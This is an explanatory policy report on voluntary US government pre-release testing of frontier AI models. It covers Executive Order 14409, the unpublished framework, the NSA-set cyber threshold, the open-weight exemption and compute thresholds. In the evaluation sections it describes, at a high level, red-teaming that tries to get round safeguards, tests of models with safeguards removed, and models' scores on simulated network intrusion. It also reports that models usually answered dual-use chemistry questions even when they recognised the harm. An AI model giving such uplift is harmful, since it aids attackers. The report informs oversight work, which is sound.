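# Voluntary pre-release government testing of frontier AI models in the United States: scope, thresholds and the open-weight exemption

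## What is pre-release government testing, and what makes a model open-weight?

In pre-release government testing, an AI developer lets government specialists examine a model before the public can use it. The specialists look for abilities that could affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a person make a chemical weapon, and tell the developer what they find. In the United States, developers take part voluntarily. A small centre in the Commerce Department has run these tests since 2024. It began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice.

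On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump added a separate, voluntary track for testing. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. The government had not published the resulting August framework by September, and most public information about it comes from press reports. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with leading hacking abilities and exempts models whose weights anyone can download. The exemption therefore depends on the difference between publishing a model's weights and offering access to the model as a service.

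### Weights, and who holds them

Most of the models in question are large language models, which take in text and produce text, and can also operate other software if connected to it. Such a model consists almost entirely of numbers called weights, usually many billions of them. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the developer's software compares the prediction with the fragment that followed and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough of these corrections, the weights hold what the model has learned, such as French grammar or how to spot a flaw in a web server.

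Developers then train the model further to answer helpfully and to decline some requests, so trained refusals are also stored in the weights. Filters that scan questions and answers are separate programs that run alongside the model. The code that runs the model is short compared with the file of weights, and much of it is common knowledge in the field, so anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

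The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Users send requests to the developer's service through a website, an app or their own software, and get answers back. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and answers, keep records, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

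An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without the developer's knowledge, or fine-tune it (train it further), which may weaken its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the testing centre's page on the NIST website, describes GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, as an open-weight model. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre. A model that is also offered through a paid service is still open-weight if people can download it, even though many use the service instead.

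People often call such models "open-source", but the term is imprecise. In ordinary software, open source means that the author publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. A file of weights is more like a finished program without its source code. It runs, and a skilled person can modify it, but nobody can tell from the file how the developer produced it. The closest equivalent to a model's source code is its training data and training code. A fully open-source release includes both along with the weights, and puts no serious restriction on use. Some looser definitions accept a detailed description of the data instead of the data itself. Many open-weight developers publish much less and keep the training data private.

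The difference matters a lot to scientists who want to reproduce a model, but rather little to a government worried about hacking, because running or retraining a model requires the weights but not the original data.

### The stages of a release

Developers usually start by using a model internally. Their staff test it, fix it and often use it in their own projects. Some models then go to trusted partners, a limited set of outside organisations that get early access chiefly so that they can repair their defences. The last stage is general release, when the public or any paying customer can use the model.

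Anthropic's Mythos shows why a developer might stop at the middle stage. In May 2026, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* that Anthropic had given the model to a group of American companies instead of releasing it to the public. The worry was that Mythos was so good at finding critical software vulnerabilities that giving everyone access at once could set off a security crisis.

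The developer of a closed model releases it by opening a service, and can do so gradually, starting with a few customers and tightening the filters as it learns how people misuse the model. The developer of an open-weight model releases it by uploading a file, and the release is then complete. Before the upload, however, the weights are as private as those of a closed model. The developer can use the model internally, show it to partners and give it to government evaluators, just as Anthropic or OpenAI can, so open weights don't make pre-release testing technically impossible.

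A government can test a model at any of these points. Testing during internal use leaves the most time to act on a bad result, though the model may still change afterwards. The American AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart described what they had tested before release as "a version of" o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A test during the partner stage examines something closer to the finished product, but people outside the company already have access to it. Governments also test after general release, when the developer of a closed model can still change the service. An open-weight model is already in circulation by then, so the results can only inform people about it. Evaluators can examine published weights without the developer's cooperation, and the American centre has assessed GLM-5.2.

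### What evaluators do with early access

The 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 is a fairly typical example. OpenAI gave the two institutes access to the model for a limited period before release. Engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both institutes ran separate but complementary tests in three areas, which NIST listed as cyber capabilities, biological capabilities, and software and AI development. They shared their findings with OpenAI before the model's public release.

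In each area, the evaluator sets tasks and counts how many the model completes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes some of these tasks. The institute's cyber tasks have four levels of difficulty. In 2023, models could complete apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience. By 2025, they had begun to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require ten or more years. In chemistry and biology, the institute asks open-ended questions, has the model write laboratory protocols, and tests whether it can diagnose failed experiments.

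Many of the harder tasks need a series of actions, so the evaluator gives the model tools, such as a way to run commands on a computer, and lets it work until it submits an answer. US AISI's (2024) report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet breaks down the model's success on cyber tasks by category. For the software tasks, it also records how many messages the model went through before submitting and how long its tools ran. These details matter because a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with those tools, in that many steps, for those evaluators, in the days or weeks they had it.

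DualChem, a newer test, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre and published in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The government chose the subject. Earlier chemistry tests had concentrated on plainly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It aims to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67 percent.

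When models recognised that a question had a possible harmful use, they still answered in most cases, and how often they answered did not vary with the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers had expected. Scale produced these results on its own test, and answering written questions accurately is not the same as making something in a laboratory. Scale keeps the questions secret because developers' models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely.

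DualChem touches on a problem common to all of this work, which is that a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. An evaluator who asks for help with an attack and is refused learns about the model's safeguards but hardly anything about its ability. Evaluators therefore want two versions of the model. With the safeguards in place, they can try to get round them to measure how much protection the public version offers. The American institute did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and built an automated grader, itself a language model, to judge the responses. With the safeguards off, evaluators can measure what the model is able to do. Developers "frequently" supply the centre with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the centre's agreements of May 2026.

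The results go to the developer, which decides what to do with them. If they are also published, this can happen weeks after the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records that Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. The test took place before that date, but the public read about it four weeks after release, when MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported the joint results on 19 November.

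### The American testing centre and its agreements

The centre goes back to an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. Some sources date its founding to that year, while TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* puts the formal founding in February 2024. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these memoranda it would receive major new models before and after their public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it also planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within months.

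In June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he criticised censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised innovators relief from both. The centre's duties changed less than this rhetoric suggested. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors. That duty helps explain why the centre examines a Chinese open-weight model whose developer has no visible agreement with it.

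On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, though its count of five leaves out Meta. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and let specialists from other parts of the government take part.

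That day, NIST also reported a running total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST had just mentioned assessments both before and after release but did not say how many of the evaluations belonged to each group, so the total does not show how many models the government checked before the public got them.

The centre's name changed for a second time in autumn 2026. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, also applies the rule to agency websites and public communications. By 12 October Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was calling the centre the Center for Advancing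 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order probably prompted the renaming, but NIST's page on the centre gives neither a date nor a reason for it. The duties listed there match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, so it is unclear how well it can carry out those duties.

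The centre's agreements predate the June 2026 order and are separate from it. They are between individual companies and a body inside the Commerce Department. Senator Ted Budd (2026), writing to two White House officials about the centre that June, noted that the order gives directions to the Treasury Secretary and to the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. When the May agreements appeared, the order was only a press rumour, and the rumoured version made review mandatory. Tom's Hardware expected the agreements and the order to run in parallel but could not tell how they would interact.

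The order applies to a model because of its cyber capabilities, whereas the centre also tests for biological and chemical dangers. A model with weak hacking capabilities but strong chemistry capabilities would fall outside the order, but the centre could still examine it under an agreement with its developer. NIST did not distinguish between open-weight and closed models when it announced the agreements of May 2026.

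## What does the June 2026 executive order ask of developers?

### From Mythos to a signed order

The order grew out of Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model. The company announced the model's restricted release in April 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Lawyers writing on Mondaq said Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the order because such models could find and exploit serious vulnerabilities at scale and on their own.

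This was a marked change for the administration. On his first day in office Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his officials had since resisted most proposals that might slow the industry. Now some of them spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them.

The draft order that followed in May was much milder. Tech Policy Press reported that both the draft and the final order called the review voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The Next Web, a technology news site, described the draft as proposing mandatory testing. Tech Policy Press is probably more reliable here because its account is based on the wording of the two texts.

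The drafts differed in how long the government could have a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony after technology executives had assembled at the White House, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. He said he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

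Who persuaded him is much less certain. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site relaying reports by CBS News and Axios, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, reportedly lobbied him directly, but it marks the claim as unconfirmed. It also says OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies that wanted 14 days. If that is right, two of the developers most likely to hand over a model were negotiating the length of the review rather than trying to stop it.

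On 2 June Trump signed a revised order in private. The new text cut the 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses the existing testing centre, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. BGR found no other notable difference between the two versions.

### What a developer can do under section 3

Most of the order concerns defending government networks and other important computer systems. Section 3, which is only a few paragraphs long, covers testing. In it, Trump gave the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

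Under that framework, developers "would be able to" do certain things, but none of them is required. Section 3 places duties only on officials, so a developer that ignores it breaks no rule in the order.

A developer can first ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capabilities reach a threshold that the government sets. It can ask during development, when there is time to change a release plan. The benchmarks are classified, so the developer can't easily work out the answer alone, although officials may share assessments "as appropriate". The order includes no deadline for the government's reply, no single office to write to and no procedure for contesting the result.

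If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order does not specify whether "access" means an account on the company's service, a version with the safeguards removed, or a copy of the weights. Section 3 also does not address the test results, and it gives officials no power to delay a release or demand a fix, whatever the tests find.

Finally, the developer can work with the government to select the trusted partners who get the model early. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing early customers on commercial grounds might well pass over a rural hospital, so the government has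 a plausible reason to want to help choose them.

It is hard to tell from the word "collaborate" how much of a say this is. A lawsuit over the framework produced some evidence about the practice, because the government had to list the records it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report by the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the list. It includes 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that are dated from 25 June to 17 September and identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy.

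It looks as if companies propose customers and officials clear them. The earliest of these records predates the finished framework by about five weeks, which suggests that officials started selecting partners before they had completed the rules for doing so. However, the emails are secret, and the exchange may have been more even than the word "cleared" implies.

### When the 30 days run

Under section 3(b)(ii), the government has up to 30 days with a model before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports instead place this period before the model's public release. The word "other" suggests that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model.

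Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October and release it publicly on 1 December. Under the order's wording, government access could begin on 1 September and would come before these partners' access. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, government access would begin on 1 November, a month after the partners got the model. By then the government could no longer influence who got the model first, and any danger from the partner release would already be present.

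With the same partner date of 1 October, access would have been allowed from 3 July under the 90 days in the May draft, and from 17 September under the 14 days that some in the industry wanted.

Mythos shows why the drafters might have preferred the earlier end point. If the order had been in force in the spring, the government's period would have fallen in the weeks before Anthropic's partners got the model. A period tied to public release would not have begun until Anthropic set a release date, by which time a group of private companies would already have had the model.

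The earlier end point also has drawbacks. After a test on 1 September, the developer can go on changing the model for three months before the public sees it. At the August briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. That is easy to reconcile with the order if the partner stage lasts a week, but much harder if it lasts two months. Government review could also delay access for organisations that need the model to find and repair their own flaws, though it need not do so if the 30 days overlap with the company's internal testing, and 30 days is a maximum.

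The order counts back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", so its wording fits badly when a developer releases directly to the public. The natural solution would be to count from the public release, but the order does not provide for this. The August framework may address this case. Press accounts of the framework mention a "30-day pre-release" period, which could refer to either kind of release.

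### Protections for the developer

A company that hands over an unreleased model risks having it leaked or stolen. A rival that obtained the weights would have the product without paying to train it, and a foreign intelligence service would have a capable hacking tool. Even information about the model's strengths and release date is commercially valuable.

The order makes government access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. Limits on use would presumably stop an agency that received a model for testing from using it for anything else. The order gives no detail on any of these requirements, and the framework should supply it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed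 doors* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August, citing several unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings, that the framework would require high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who used them. Employees' access would also be limited during the 30 days. The report does not specify whether this means government employees, the developer's own or both, which matters to a company that wants to keep working on its model during the review. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, so more people would need access than if one office did it.

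Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If a developer's model leaked from a government computer, the developer would have to rely on another law or on an agreement it had signed before handing the model over.

### The bar on mandatory licensing

Administration officials and their critics both cite Section 3(c) when they discuss how far the order goes. It provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Such a requirement would make developers get government approval before building or releasing a model. The clause applies to the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, and so to every stage from training onwards.

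The clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the administration could still rely on another statute if a suitable one existed. Legal analysts at Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump was giving up very little, because he could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. They expected courts to block any attempt.

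The order never mentions open weights or open source. Section 3 refers simply to AI models, and a developer planning to publish its weights could ask for an assessment or offer early access on the same terms as OpenAI. The words "publication" and "distribution" also fit uploading a file of weights, perhaps better than they fit opening a paid service. The reported exemption for open-weight models therefore comes from the August framework, not the June order.

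### A finished framework that nobody published

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The Next Web reported that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

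The next day, officials went over it with companies at the White House. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative outlet the Daily Signal, lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as attendees. *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft in its headline. Two days after the meeting, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement.

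Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House had no plan to release the framework's text (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details. The order does not require the framework to be published. It requires a classified benchmarking process, which might explain why officials would hide the tests and the threshold. But it does not call for the framework itself to be classified, and a document explaining how a company requests a review could in principle omit the threshold.

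Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records, and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Joe Allen gave the organisation's reasons: the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, the participating companies or the legal basis, and it had a history of using regulatory power to favour some companies over others. Allen also wrote that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. The order does not give it that power, but the records about cleared partners lend some support to his related claim that officials are choosing which customers get access.

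The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

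The government withheld it, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption that protects internal government deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. It wrote that disclosing the material "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

Some of these grounds are stronger than others. Secrecy is plausible for a threshold for hacking ability, since the threshold could help an adversary learn what American agencies can and cannot defend against. The protection for deliberations is less convincing because it normally covers advice given before a decision, and the White House had called the framework complete three months earlier. That protection applies much more clearly to another withheld record, a draft order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, which includes discussion of legal authority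 with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government also said it could not release even part of any record, which is a strong claim about seven pages of procedure. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of this.

The government does not appear to have published the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House was still withholding the text. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner discussed the framework in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal publication Lawfare. At the end of October, the government was still defending the decision to keep it secret.

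### What secrecy means for developers who were not briefed

Axios reported on 4 August that companies not invited to that day's White House briefing still did not know what the framework contained. They can read the order, but not the definition of a covered model, the security terms for handing one over or the criteria for trusted partners. They therefore cannot tell investors whether a planned release might involve a month of government access. Competitors that attended the briefing can plan their schedules and contracts around those terms.

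*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticizes the framework's secrecy. It reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Tom Chavez, an investor in AI start-ups, and Arthur Rothrock, the founder of a legal software company, filed declarations supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

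The practical harm to most developers is probably small. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and a company whose model is well below the threshold has nothing to submit. The harm falls mainly on developers that are approaching the frontier but took no part in the discussions. Open-weight developers are reportedly exempt, but they know of the exemption only from press accounts, so they cannot check how the government defines an open model or what might bring one back within the framework.

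Companies inside the process also lacked some basic information. In a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, sources said it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government, who would review the models and how to define a covered one. One source summed up the official definition as "you know when you're making a new" frontier model. A White House official replied that the administration was still working with industry on implementation. In principle, the order lets a developer that missed the briefing ask whether its model is covered, but more than a month after the framework was completed, people following the process could not say where to send the question.

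## Which models reach the threshold for testing, and who decides?

The National Security Agency decides whether a model reaches the threshold for testing, whichever office ends up taking the developer's question. The NSA spies on foreign communications and computer networks and helps protect the government's classified systems, so it employs many of the people best placed to judge how well a model can hack. It isn't a regulator, and it seldom explains its decisions in public.

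### A classified test and the NSA's decision

Section 3(a) of the White House order directs the lead agencies to build a classified "benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, list the tasks or set a schedule for revising the threshold as models improve.

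The section then assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, a phrase readers have interpreted differently. Grammatically, it refers to the threshold, which would mean that the director sets the threshold and somebody else could apply it. Budd understood the order as letting the director decide about sharing assessments with developers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes the order to mean that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Liu's reading is probably right, because somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

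Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The director does not have to consult the Commerce Secretary, whose department helps to design the process through NIST, or the Treasury Secretary, who jointly leads the design work.

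This arrangement settled an argument inside the government, at least on paper. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out to clients that an intelligence agency makes the final decision instead of a civilian body like NIST. Representative Lori Trahan objected to this and wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

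The case for involving the NSA is mostly practical. A realistic hacking test needs people who know how attackers get into defended networks, and some of that knowledge is secret. But the NSA also breaks into networks itself, so it has its own uses for a model that does this well. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A threshold covering only the few most dangerous models would give it much less access than that.

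A developer can refuse to hand over a model, but the government can still assess and designate it. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, made this point in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The order's text supports him, since nothing in section 3(a) makes the designation depend on a request from the developer. The NSA could test a released model by opening an account like any other customer. The designation has few consequences of its own, though, because the order attaches no duty to it. Officials share assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn of its model's designation.

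### "State of the art" in the August framework

Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that an unnamed White House official confirmed on 3 August that the tests were final but gave no immediate details of the measures the government would use or how it would report results. As of 12 August, the White House was still deciding what NIST and the cybersecurity agency would do in the evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public knowledge of the criteria comes from people who attended or heard about the 4 August briefing.

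Sources give similar but not identical accounts of which models the framework covers. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art capabilities "in cybersecurity and hacking based on performance benchmarks" (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Sources for Axios described closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and added that the framework does not clearly define either term. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan the same.

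The difference between these accounts could matter because "national security risks" might include help with biological weapons, whereas "cybersecurity and hacking" would not. The Journal's version fits the order better, since the order authorises a threshold only for cyber capabilities. Perhaps a model has to meet both conditions, in which case the risk test would narrow the group further.

Nobody outside the process can say whether "state of the art" is a plain description of the NSA's classified threshold or a separate test. The order would allow a fixed standard, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of network unaided, but "state of the art" normally means the best that anyone has achieved, a standard that rises whenever somebody releases a better model.

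Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might fall outside it, and they warned that developers and the White House could interpret "state of the art" differently. But Meta attended the White House meeting, according to Nolan, and xAI had signed a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre in May. Both companies have enough computing power to train very large models, but whether they are covered depends on how far a model can trail the leading one and still count as state of the art.

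Developers call their products state of the art in almost every announcement, so a company that wanted to keep a new model outside the framework would have to argue that the model was not state of the art.

### Four ways to draw the line

A threshold can be based on what a model can do, how it compares with the best model, how much computation its training used, or how much revenue its developer earns. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly chosen computation, sometimes together with revenue.

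Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for the main stage of training is six operations per weight per fragment of text. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would need about 6 × 500 billion × 15 trillion, or 4.5 × 10²⁵, operations. (10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros.) That total would be well over the European Union's threshold but less than half of California's.

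| Rule | Training compute | Other test | What follows for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports |
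| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety information and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None | Classified cyber threshold | May offer the government early access |

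None of the four compute-based rules requires developers to submit to government testing before release, and all four apply to both open-weight and closed models.

The figures differ more than they appear to. The EU Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is therefore a proxy for a relative standard, much like "state of the art". A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission and can then argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the law is meant to address.

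California's count includes computation used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications, so a developer can cross the threshold after it first finishes a model. The revenue test separates large developers, which must publish a full safety framework, from smaller ones with lighter duties. New York's legislature originally used a test of more than $100 million in spending on training computation, then adopted California's revenue figure. Biden's order had no revenue test, and the Commerce Department could replace its interim figures.

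The great advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can work out before training starts whether a model will be covered, and officials can check the answer against hardware and electricity records. A capability threshold is circular by comparison, because someone has to test a model to learn whether it needs testing. The June order therefore has to give developers a way to ask whether a model is covered.

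Compute is an imperfect threshold because it measures how much training a model received rather than what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training, and a small model trained largely on hacking could be more dangerous than a huge one trained to write advertisements. Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger. It indicates which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, so it is a sensible basis for assigning paperwork, but a start-up with no sales can build a model that hacks into banks.

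### The same four models a year later

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose evaluators give four models the same 100 hacking tasks and count how many each completes. The fixed rule covers any model that scores 60 or more. The relative rule covers any model within 10 points of the best. The compute and revenue rules use California's figures, but each applies separately here. A year later, a fifth model, Elm, scores 95, while the original four are unchanged.

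| Invented model | Score | Training operations | Developer's revenue, then a year later | Fixed rule | Relative rule | Compute rule | Revenue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion, $30 billion | Covered | Covered, then not | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | 72 | 8 × 10²⁵ | $200 million, $900 million | Covered | Covered, then not | Not covered | Not covered, then covered |
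| Cedar | 62 | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 billion, $55 billion | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dogwood | 35 | 5 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion, $2 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

In the first year the relative cut-off is 70, which covers Ash and Birch. Elm raises it to 85, and both fall below it, though they can still complete every task they completed before. The revenue rule also begins to cover Birch that year because its developer found more customers, which doesn't affect what the model can do.

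The government has already tested Ash, but Ash dropping out still matters because the next developer to finish a model that scores 80 can release it without a test, even if that developer's safeguards are much worse than Ash's. A year earlier, 80 was the best score in the world, and officials wanted a month with any model that achieved it.

There are reasonable arguments for letting this happen. If the point of early access is to warn defenders about new kinds of attack, they learn little from a second model at 80, because they have had a year to use Ash to find and repair their own weaknesses. In Semafor's *View*, the columnist Reed treats such warning as the framework's real purpose and says it gives the government a head start on what is coming. A relative threshold also keeps the number of tests manageable. A fixed one would cover more models every year until it covered nearly all of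 them, unless officials kept raising it.

But the argument holds only if the repairs have been made. Many of the organisations the order is supposed to help, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, are slow to update their systems, so last year's attack may still work on them. A fixed floor alongside the relative test would deal with this, since officials could raise the floor when they had evidence that defences had caught up. The reported definition has no such floor, although the classified threshold may have one.

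A relative rule also requires officials to decide which models to compare against. They would have to decide whether "the best" includes models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, or models whose developers declined to take part. If the country's most capable hacking model never went through the government's tests, officials would set the cut-off too low or have to guess it.

### How much a score depends on the test

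Unlike the models in the invented example, real models don't have a single score, as the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 results show.

The institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from a first foothold to control of the target. It then varied how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, a model could use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. The institute found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping, and buying more takes money but no particular skill. If a government set its threshold at 12 steps, whether Opus 4.6 reached it would depend on how many tokens the evaluator allowed.

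Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack in April 2026, when the institute gave it 100 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the institute tested soon afterwards, completed the attack in two of ten.

These results are striking, but ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and the range for two successes overlaps almost all of that. A rule that covered only the best model would have picked Mythos Preview because of one extra success. A model's standing also depends on the measure. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average, so it would look fairly close to the leaders if evaluators counted steps, but would score zero if they counted only completed attacks.

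Tools have a similar effect, and a team that spends a month adapting them to a model will get more out of the model than a team that has a week. Evaluators under the order have at most 30 days, while attackers have years after a release, so the evaluators' scores will tend to be too low. A cautious agency would therefore set its threshold below the level of ability that worries it.

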